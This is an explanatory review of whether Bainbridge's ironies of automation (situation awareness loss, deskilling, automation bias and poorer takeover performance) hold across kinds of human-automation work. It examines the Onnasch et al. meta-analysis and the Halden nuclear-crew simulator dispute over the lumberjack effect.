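# Do the ironies of autonomy hold across different kinds of human-AI work?

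## What the ironies are and what it would take for them to generalise

The ironies of automation are problems that appear when a machine takes over most of a task while a person stays to supervise it and step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Designers automate a process to rely less on people, yet the human operator may become more important as the control system becomes more advanced.

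Bainbridge wrote mainly about the process industries, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. In a process plant, operators in a control room keep variables such as temperature and pressure on target. A computer might handle normal running and shutdown while people handle start-up and anything abnormal. Her five-page paper reports no experiment of its own. She draws on other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms to make an argument about what happens to a person in that position.

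Bainbridge argued that a designer who sees operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. She called this "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and thought designers gave little attention to helping operators do them.

The operators also lose practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one level to another with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has long been watching a computer may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. By the time the operator takes over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the plants of her day were relying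 on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

Most of the time, though, the operator's job is to monitor, and Bainbridge thought designers were asking for something impossible. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a written log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the company asks the operator to check a computer it installed because the computer controls the process better than the operator does. If the computer processes more variables than a person can, and does it faster,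 the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

### Situation awareness and how researchers measure it

Bainbridge noticed that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel. Researchers now study something very close to it, called situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future. An operator might see that a tank's temperature is climbing (level 1), realise that a cooling valve has stuck (level 2) and expect the tank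 to pass its safe limit within ten minutes (level 3).

Researchers can measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at unpredictable moments, asking the person questions about it, and comparing the answers with those of experts who have full knowledge of the scenario. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The other common method is to ask people afterwards to rate their own awareness on a scale.

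The two methods often disagree. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. They report that most comparisons found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating scale and the question-based measures. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well at a task may rate their awareness highly whether or not they had any. This is a serious weakness here because the worry is that a supervisor will lose track of the situation without knowing it.

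Endsley (2021) pooled 243 studies and found that questions asked while a simulation was frozen detected an expected difference in awareness 94% of the time, against 64% for questions asked while the task continued. The 94% covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%, as Moens and colleagues note. Endsley was also assessing her own technique, and its success rate will look too high if studies that found nothing went unpublished.

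Freezing a task to measure awareness is hard outside a simulator, which complicates any attempt to generalise the ironies from one kind of work to another. Eye tracking works in real settings but captures only perception. Some researchers treat good performance as a sign of good awareness, but this assumes the connection that needs testing. Some critics also doubt that awareness is a single thing. Moens and colleagues cite one who called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and others who locate it in the whole system of people and tools rather than in any one person's head.

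### From the out-of-the-loop problem to the automation conundrum

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform worse when they have been monitoring a machine and must suddenly step in. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then making the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept while working with the program. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people who read a recommendation take in less than people who work out an answer themselves. Other commonly suggested causes are fading vigilance, misplaced trust and poorer feedback from the task.

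If the amount of control matters, researchers need a way to describe how much a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the framework that most later work uses. They divide a task into four stages:

- gathering information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

A machine can handle each stage fully, partly or not at all. A satellite navigation app, for example, gathers traffic reports, analyses them and picks a route, but leaves the driving to the driver. The degree of automation depends on which stages the machine handles and how fully it handles each one. Two systems can therefore both count as "highly automated" and leave very different work to the person.

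Autonomy is related to automation, but sources differ on the boundary between them. Autonomy means a system's ability to decide and act without constant human input, within limits that people set. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, an automated system runs a fixed procedure when its defined inputs arrive, whereas an autonomous system monitors itself and its surroundings, infers what to do given its goals and adjusts when conditions change. Yet the National Academies' glossary defines "flexible autonomy" as a form of automation. Maya Indira Ganesh coined the phrase "ironies of autonomy", a play on Bainbridge's title, in a 2020 article on self-driving cars.

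Researchers disagree about whether the distinction matters for the ironies. Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, give theoretical reasons why people may experience autonomous systems differently from automated ones, which could change how the two work together. If so, findings about autopilots might transfer poorly to autonomous systems. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, instead treats AI as an advanced form of automation, to which Bainbridge's warnings apply along with five new ironies. She argues that the old difficulties remain as long as people still have to correct the machine's mistakes, however its behaviour is produced. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation that needs to be tested against evidence from each kind of work.

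Endsley's broadest statement of the problem is her 2017 automation conundrum. As designers add more automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to know the critical facts and less able to take over manually. "More" automation can mean more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of tasks. The conundrum resembles the lumberjack effect, Christopher Wickens's claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse.

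Reliability is an important part of the conundrum because its inclusion implies that engineers cannot solve the problem simply by making the machine better. Unless the machine is perfect, each improvement gives the supervisor less reason to pay attention. But the claim is only about how badly people cope once a failure has happened, and a more reliable machine still fails less often.

### Three links that a field can test separately

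The general claim is a chain of at least three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Researchers often state them as one. A 2015 U.S. Air Force report, for example, lists as a single challenge the lowering of situation awareness under automation "leading to out-of-the-loop performance decrements".

**The awareness link is the claim that more autonomy lowers situation awareness.** Researchers test it by comparing people doing the same task at different degrees of automation and measuring what they know, preferably without relying on self-ratings. The link can fail because a person who no longer has to steer or adjust valves may use the spare attention to look around. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planning more when the aircraft itself had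 an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. Endsley accepts that awareness is sometimes better with an autopilot, and concludes that it becomes more variable. The effect on awareness could therefore differ considerably between fields, depending on whether people use the freed attention for the task or for something else, such as their phones.

**The takeover link is that lower awareness worsens takeover performance.** The measured correlation is modest for a link that sounds almost true by definition. In her 2021 analysis, Endsley reported an average correlation between awareness and performance of about 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected that she had averaged only the statistically significant or nearly significant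 results. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the average was 0.29.

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) searched more widely and found a pooled correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, based on 678 correlations from 77 papers. At that level, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness is strongly related to performance in some settings and unrelated in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), the latest meta-analysis, covers 87 studies and also reports a moderate positive association.

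The criticism of the 0.46 looks right, because a method that drops weak results is bound to find strong ones. It is less clear what the lower figures imply for takeovers. They cover performance of all kinds, while the ironies concern the minutes after a machine fails, when awareness may matter more than usual. But an experienced operator might regain awareness quickly, or cope by following a well-practised procedure. A better test would measure awareness just before a failure and performance just after it. Endsley and Kiris came close to this in 1995, but with only one laboratory task.

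**The design link is that the loss matters enough to change the design.** More automation can be worthwhile even if it causes a real loss at takeover. Suppose that a higher degree of automation improves performance by 5 points while the machine works and worsens it by 40 points when the machine fails. On average, the change improves performance as long as the machine fails in fewer than one case in nine (5 ÷ 45, or about 11%). Averages are a poor guide where one bad takeover can kill people, and the conundrum complicates the calculation because greater reliability makes failures rarer but increases the loss in each. Still, anyone who wants to argue from the ironies to a design needs some estimate of how often the machine fails and how large the loss is when it does.

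The answer also depends on how fast things go wrong and how easily the process can be stopped. Bainbridge's remedies vary with both. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can run safely by itself for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. When a fault develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, human awareness can't help, so the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The hard cases lie between these extremes, such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop and whose crew may have just enough time for their awareness and skill to decide the outcome.

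### Lost awareness, deskilling and automation bias

Writers call three different human problems the ironies and often treat them as one. Endsley and Kiris attributed the out-of-the-loop problem to a possible loss of skills and of situation awareness. These two losses have different timescales and remedies.

Loss of awareness can set in within a single session, and time to look around may repair it, which is why the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms came in early. Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability to do a task after a machine has been doing or assisting it. It builds up much more slowly, and only practice reverses it. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that was impossible. Either problem can occur without the other. A pilot may know exactly what the aircraft is doing and still fly it badly by hand, or fly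 very well by hand and have no idea why the autopilot has just disconnected.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It happens while the machine is still running, so it does not depend on a person having to take over. Endsley describes one way it happens, in which people anchor on the system's recommendation and then look for information to confirm or reject it, instead of judging the case afresh. People can make this mistake even when their skills have not declined and they can see all the facts.

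Which ironies a study can detect depends on how long it runs and whom it tests. An hour-long laboratory study of volunteers who have just learned the task can reveal lost awareness or automation bias, but not deskilling, because the volunteers have no long-standing skill to lose. Comparing professionals' unaided work before and after months of using a machine can reveal deskilling, but it provides little evidence of whether they could take over from the machine halfway through a task.

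## Eighteen laboratory experiments pooled

The main statistical support for a general effect is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published in 2014. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The tasks included air traffic control, supervising drones, handling ice on an aircraft and running a spacecraft's life support.

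The team was testing the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. Besides the trade-off between routine and takeover performance, they expected a higher degree of automation to reduce workload. They also expected it to reduce situation awareness if people turned their spare attention to something else. Some individual experiments had found the trade-off, others had not, and a few had suggested that a medium degree of automation was best. Many were also too small for a null result to be much evidence against an effect.

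### Turning experiments into rankings

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which express how large a difference is. Few of the original papers reported them, so Onnasch's team used rankings instead.

For each experiment, the researchers first ranked the conditions by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it handled a later stage of the task, handled a stage more fully, or both, and working with no aid ranked lowest. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They correlated the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposed) to +1 (identical), and averaged the taus across experiments.

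Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation and only the highest improves performance. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3. The outcome ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, because the two lower conditions share first and second place. Tau compares the conditions in pairs. There are three pairs: one ties on the outcome, and in the other two the more automated condition does better. With no ties in the automation ranks, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the square root of all pairs times untied pairs:

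(2 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.816

Tau does not measure the size of a difference. In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of +1 or −1, whether it is one second or one minute. A real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie, which moves tau towards zero. An average tau of −.34 for takeovers therefore does not mean that they got 34% worse. Nobody can convert it into seconds or errors, so it is poorly suited to weighing the drawbacks of automation against its benefits.

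### What the averages show

| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Takeover performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the first is strong. Twelve of the 16 experiments found better routine performance with more automation, three found no relation and one found the opposite. For takeover performance, five of the nine results were negative, three were at or very near zero and one was positive. For situation awareness, five were negative, four were zero and two were positive.

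The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double them to about .06 for takeover performance and .10 for awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold. A one-tailed test is easier to defend when nobody expects the opposite result, but some experiments had already found it. In one by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002, people whose aid acted by itself unless vetoed took over better than people whose aid only made recommendations. The first group had apparently spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, though differences in time pressure and practice made the comparison less clear.

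The awareness figure also mixes lost awareness with a separate problem, automation bias. Onnasch's team counted direct measures of awareness, such as questions asked while a simulation was frozen, together with automation bias errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice.

One of the five negative results shows how this affects the average. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed faults, a third had one that also recommended what to do, and a fourth had one that also carried out the recommendation once the student agreed. After a run of correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

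In the three groups with an aid, 43%, 50% and 36% of students respectively accepted the wrong diagnosis, and these differences were not significant. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. The experiment's tau for situation awareness is −.71, the value the method gives when the unaided group does best and the three aided groups tie. It therefore reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, and can't be used to tell whether a more extensive aid is worse. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

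### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch's team then looked at why the trade-off was stronger in some experiments than in others. They found no effect of the number of tasks people had to juggle or the design of the display, though with so few experiments they could easily have missed one. It did seem to matter whether an experiment compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action.

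In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), airline pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail and left the response to them. Another also recommended a response.

Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of this line. In those six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for takeover performance, compared with −.34 for takeover performance in the whole set. Onnasch's team offered an explanation similar to Endsley and Kiris's point about active and passive processing. They suggested that people who choose each action themselves may keep a better grasp of the situation because of the generation effect, which is the tendency to remember things better when you produce them yourself.

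The most striking number in the meta-analysis, −.90, is based on only two experiments. Of the six, only Manzey and colleagues' study and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011) have a tau for takeover performance. The values are −.82 and −1. Both experiments came from the same Berlin research group, and two of its members also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The average for the other seven experiments that measured takeovers is only −.17.

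In the 2012 experiment, too, the drop did not occur where the boundary claim requires it. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks. They all worked by hand in the first and last, and the aided groups had their aids in the middle three. Manzey and colleagues compared the first and last blocks on three measures. More automation did not detectably harm the accuracy or speed of diagnosis. It affected only how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. On that measure, students who had used the most automated aid got slightly worse, while the other two groups improved. The paper itself calls these indications "weak".

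The significant result came from combining the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third. One of those two had received recommendations and the other had not, so the supposed boundary falls between them, yet both had improved. The difference appeared one stage later, between being told what to do and having the machine do it. The tau of −.82 reflects the reverse of the pattern in the worked example, with two conditions tied and the most automated one worst.

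Differences in practice may explain this better than differences in awareness. The two less automated groups controlled the oxygen by hand during faults throughout the experiment, while the third group let the machine do it for two hours. In the last block, students who had practised more did better. Losing practice is also a drawback of automation, but it is different from losing track of the situation.

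The boundary has somewhat better support as a claim about wrong advice. In the icing experiment, both aids helped pilots when accurate and hurt them when inaccurate, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) similarly found that wrong advice in a simulated military command task did the most damage when the aid named a single best decision. But the life-support experiment found no such difference among its three aids. These experiments also concern automation bias rather than takeovers.

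### Is a medium degree of automation best?

Before the meta-analysis, common advice was to choose a medium degree of automation, which seemed to offer help from the machine while keeping the person involved. This advice drew heavily on Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who kept more control lost less situation awareness. Designers had traditionally assigned each job wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. Endsley and Kaber took up the idea of an intermediate level in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared a range of levels in a task that changed from moment to moment.

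Onnasch's team rejected the advice as a general rule. If each increase in automation improves routine performance and also worsens takeovers, no increase brings the benefit without the harm, and the right degree depends on how much a designer cares about each. Where takeovers are a serious concern, the team instead recommended that people keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out, which in practice still looks a lot like medium automation.

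The method does not fully support the rejection. Kendall's tau can show that takeovers tend to get worse as automation increases, but it shows little about the shape of the decline. Tau is −1 if takeovers get significantly worse with each increase across three degrees of automation, and −.82 if they stay level and then drop at the highest degree. These values are close, but in the second case a designer could move from the low to the medium degree without making takeovers worse. The team acknowledged that rankings could not show whether the trade-off was linear.

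The life-support experiment followed the second pattern. Adding recommendations to diagnosis did not detectably worsen performance at takeover. It also did not speed up routine work, since both groups took about 28 seconds to identify a fault, compared with 21 seconds with the most automated aid. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the middle option, but it also contradicts the idea that every increase in automation worsens performance at takeover.

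### Later tests

A more recent experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), provides the effect size that the meta-analysis lacked. It gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. Half had a system that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to judge whether the aircraft would come too close (a conflict). The other half had a system that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Each system missed six of 30 conflicts, which the student had to notice and resolve.

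Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (d = 0.46, just under half a standard deviation). They resolved about as many of them as the other group, with no significant difference. This supports the lumberjack effect for speed, and the comparison does cross the boundary between analysing and choosing. But because the higher system both chose the action and carried it out, it is unclear which of the two caused the delay.

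Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their experiment also cannot show whether lost awareness caused the delay. They did ask students every three minutes about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. An earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust in the automation to slower takeovers. The new one did not reproduce that link, and across both conditions students caught more of the missed conflicts after their trust had risen. So far, the evidence for the delay seems stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

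"Takeover" also means something different here than in the life-support experiment, where everybody knew the aid was gone. In the air traffic task, the automation kept running and silently missed a conflict, so part of the 12 seconds may have passed before the student realised anything was wrong. Onnasch's team had defined takeover performance by complete breakdowns, so the newer study is a partial replication at best. For many real systems, though, a silent miss may be the more realistic failure.

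Recent meta-analyses have mostly addressed related questions. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, in which people and machines exchange parts of a task as conditions change. Johnson found lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety, but these results do not show what happens when a fixed, higher degree of automation fails. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* found that, of seven factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. If so, an average across tasks may be a poor guide to any single task.

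### Who took part

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, most of whom had only just learned the task. Experts might recover faster from a failure, or they might have more to lose, but experiments on novices can't show which.

In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, singled out the four experiments that had not used students. One tested air traffic controllers, one tested airline pilots and two tested military personnel, some of whom were new to the task. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. All five results showing that awareness fell as automation increased therefore came from students.

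Only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers, measured takeover performance. Its tau was zero for takeovers and for every other outcome. Onnasch's team reported that using experts did not change the trade-off, but a single experiment could hardly have shown that it did. The zero is also weak evidence that experts avoid the trade-off, because it comes from one experiment and the ranking method records a zero whenever a study finds no significant difference.

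Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might predict performance in simple work, and said its averages would probably be stronger without the four experiments. Leaving those out does strengthen the averages, to about −.38 for takeover performance and −.40 for awareness. The two objected to applying the averages to complex work, where they saw almost no evidence for them. They also had doubts about the ranking method.

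Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, conceded much of this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They called the lack of real operators in complex settings "an obvious drawback" and explained that few such data existed when they did the analysis. They noted that aviation accident reports often point to the same problems, and they rejected Jamieson and Skraaning's stronger claim, based on a nuclear simulator study, that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. But they agreed that whether the effect applies to real work was still an open question.

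## Nuclear control-room crews and the dispute over real work

The nuclear study in that exchange is one of the few tests of the lumberjack effect on professionals doing something close to their own job. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported on licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. A computer handled a larger or smaller share of the crews' operating procedure. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well crews dealt with failures. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

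The data are much older than the paper. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, say the experiment took place in 2002 at the laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. Other researchers ran it, and Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the results. As Wickens and colleagues point out, the original researchers had not designed it to test the lumberjack effect. This explains several of the gaps critics later found.

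### A stuck valve and a procedure that could not continue

Nuclear operators do much of their work by following procedures step by step. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen and can take over some tasks, such as checking whether the plant is ready for the next step or sending a command to the equipment. In one study, eight crews of three operators each used four versions of the procedure, one manual and three with increasing automation. Because every crew used all four, the researchers could compare each crew with itself.

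Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenario in detail in a 2024 reply to their critics. For about the first half hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve closed afterwards. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The plant then no longer met the conditions for the next step, so the automated procedure could not continue. The correct response was to close the block valve coupled to the stuck relief valve.

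Next, a disturbance such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump brought the pressure relief system into use. With a relief valve stuck open, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall rapidly, so the crew needed to close the block valve quickly. Finally, the reactor shut itself down, which set off the relief system again and exposed the same fault a third time. The scenario had four variants, each with a different failed valve and disturbance, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the four degrees of automation.

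The Halden researchers devised their own measure of awareness, the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been to how events unfolded, on a scale from 1 to 6. Plant experts had judged the same parameters in advance, and operators scored well if they agreed with the experts.

| Measure | Result as the degree of automation rose | What the lumberjack effect predicts |
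|---|---|---|
| Response time after the failure | No significant difference | Slower |
| Task performance after the failure | No significant difference | Worse |
| Workload | No significant difference | Lower |
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Higher | Lower |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the system | Worse | Disputed |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | Disputed |

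Jamieson and Skraaning drew a stronger conclusion from this in some passages than in others. In their abstract, they advise practitioners to "use caution" in extending the lumberjack effect from simple work to complex work. Wickens and colleagues quote a much stronger line from the paper, that the model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". In their published reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning began by correcting what they called a misrepresentation, but they did not soften their sceptical conclusion.

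### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues argued that the experiment was not a proper test, for five reasons. Endsley largely agreed in a 2024 commentary. The replies vary in strength.

The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation breaks down or gives bad advice. In this experiment, the fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system, which was there to help the crew deal with plant equipment, never suggested a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues thought it quite plausible that more help of this kind would leave fault management unharmed, or even improve it.

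Skraaning and Jamieson think this definition of failure is too narrow. The procedure stopped because it met a situation it could not handle, and the crew had to work out what to do. That is close to what Bainbridge worried about, and Endsley disagreed with Wickens and colleagues here, accepting that the failure was representative of many real ones. In this respect, the experiment looks like a fair test of one kind of takeover, but it did not test the kind in which the automation keeps running and misleads the crew.

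Another weakness is that the failure was hardly a surprise. Each crew met a stuck relief valve in the first half hour of a scenario and twice more in that scenario, then went through three further scenarios with another stuck valve. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that crews did not simply learn the solution. Crews differed in whether they discovered the block valve, when in a scenario they used it and how long they took, so the task stayed hard. But a crew that has seen a fault before is at least looking for it, and the out-of-the-loop problem is supposed to be worst for people who are not expecting one.

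**The awareness measure may have captured something else.** Wickens and colleagues distinguished knowing that a valve matters from knowing whether it is open. IPAQ's questions cover only the first. The usual freeze-and-question technique tests the second, which is what an operator needs to know during a failure. The researchers also suspected that IPAQ partly measured general knowledge of the plant.

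The suspicion about general knowledge is the weaker half of this criticism. The same operators worked at all four degrees of automation, and they did not know more about nuclear plants on the automated runs than on the manual one. General knowledge could raise everyone's score, but it can't easily produce a trend across conditions. A better explanation of this kind is that the more automated procedures may have drawn attention to the parameters the experts had chosen as important. Operators would then score higher on those parameters without necessarily understanding better what the plant was doing.

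Skraaning and Jamieson defend the measure partly by its history. Halden researchers had earlier tracked operators' eyes to see whether they looked at the displays that mattered. In two separate studies, those scores correlated with a freeze-and-question measure built for control rooms, at a magnitude of about 0.5. Scoring eye movements by hand took too long, so the researchers devised IPAQ to capture some of the same information without interrupting the crew. That is a reasonable motive for building the questionnaire, but the correlations were found for eye tracking, not for IPAQ. Skraaning and Jamieson also say that no awareness measure has been validated well enough for process control. If they are right, this weakens their own positive finding as much as it weakens the criticism.

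Endsley added that operators filled in the questionnaire at the end, when they might have worked out what had been going on. The reply was that the valve problem recurred throughout and that, as Endsley herself had written, experienced people keep updating their picture of events as they work. This doesn't really answer her objection, because an operator who understood the fault only in the last few minutes could still give the experts' answers.

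Skraaning and Jamieson are right to reject another of Endsley's criticisms. She doubted the awareness result because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. When the same people take part in every condition, those intervals reflect stable differences between people, which the statistical test removes. Readers can therefore infer little from the overlap about whether the conditions differ.

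The result still isn't very firm. The 2018 slides give p = .05 for an overall difference between the four conditions, and the rejoinder gives p = .01 for a steady upward trend. The slides' degrees of freedom (63, or 3 × 21) imply that the analysis used scores from 22 individual operators. Three operators in one crew experience the same events, so their scores are not fully independent. If the analysis treated them as independent, the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest.

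Jamieson and Skraaning also complained of a double standard, since the meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others had accepted indirect measures of awareness. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make IPAQ a better measure of awareness. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that awareness fell, but it is too weak to show that awareness rose.

**The operators' ratings were consistent with the effect.** As the degree of automation rose, operators reported working less well with the system and having more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop, and both trends were statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the ratings because they did not suit the argument, and asked why anyone had collected them if they were of so little use.

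Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the lumberjack effect makes no prediction about how people feel, and that operators may have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar. Some caution is justified, since Moens and colleagues found that self-ratings of awareness are unreliable. But professionals who say that a system leaves them struggling to follow a procedure may have noticed a problem that performance scores from only eight crews could not reveal. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation in air traffic control and defence, made the related point in another 2024 commentary that experts manage their own workload and can often tell when a way of working would fail under harder conditions, even if they coped this time.

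**Eight crews may be too few.** Suppose that more automation slowed crews by as much as it slowed the students in Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, just under half a standard deviation. If the differences within crews were about as variable as those between students, a comparison of two conditions across eight crews would detect that effect only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect would have to be roughly 1.2 standard deviations. These figures are rough, and a test that uses all four conditions would do somewhat better, but the study could easily have missed an ordinary-sized effect.

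The experiment's realism made this worse. Skraaning and Jamieson point to the large differences in the crews' behaviour as evidence that the task had not become too easy, but those differences also make an effect of automation harder to detect. Using a different disturbance in each condition adds to the problem, and the 2018 slides list this extra variation among the possible criticisms.

Their strongest answer is a reanalysis that added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 94%. The differences were still far from significant (p = .78 for response time and .70 for task performance). They complain with some justice that Endsley ignored this evidence. However, statistical power depends on the assumed effect size, which the rejoinder does not give. If the 94% is the chance of detecting a very large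 effect, there could still be a moderate one.

**The experiment did not measure routine performance.** The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, and the experiment tested only the latter. That side matters more for the ironies, so the omission is less serious than it sounds. But the automation may not have changed the work enough to matter. If the most automated version did not help crews in routine operation, there is less reason to expect it to hurt them when it failed.

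A companion experiment from the same year, at a simulator in France, partly fills the gap. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not change awareness, workload or performance after failures. This fits the lumberjack effect's prediction for routine work but not its prediction for failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. The statistics imply that there were only six of them, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

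Given these objections, the experiment shows only that a few crews, repeatedly facing a fault in the plant, had no large loss from using a more automated procedure. That result still does not support the lumberjack effect. It justifies Jamieson and Skraaning's advice to be cautious, but not the claim that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers.

### What counts as an automation failure

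The argument about the stuck valve grew into a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Its starting point was Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which used three aviation events to argue that researchers define failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Under the narrow definition, only a breakdown of the automation itself counts, which excludes accidents in which working automation acts on a faulty sensor. The broad definition, proposed by Sebok and Wickens in 2017, includes any unexpected behaviour by the automation. It covers so much that two studies of "automation failure" could have almost nothing in common.

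They proposed a classification instead:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function | An automatic function loses power |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation and the system around it work badly together | A misconfigured sensor triggers erratic behaviour |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it | The automation enters a hidden mode |
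| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misunderstand or misuse the automation, often for organisational reasons | Poor training leaves operators unfamiliar with it |

The stuck valve fits best in the systemic category, because the procedure system worked as its designers intended but the underlying equipment failed. Van Paassen and colleagues, whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote with approval, argued that to a control-room operator, anything that takes away the automation's help is a failure of the automation, wherever the fault lies.

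The classification matters to the ironies only if people cope differently with different kinds of failure. Endsley objected that nobody had shown this, and Skraaning and Jamieson conceded that they had no such evidence for their categories. She also thought the classification mixed causes with effects and blamed operators for slips. They answered that it was never meant to be a causal model, and that most of the listed slips already pointed to factors such as poor training, excessive workload and company policy.

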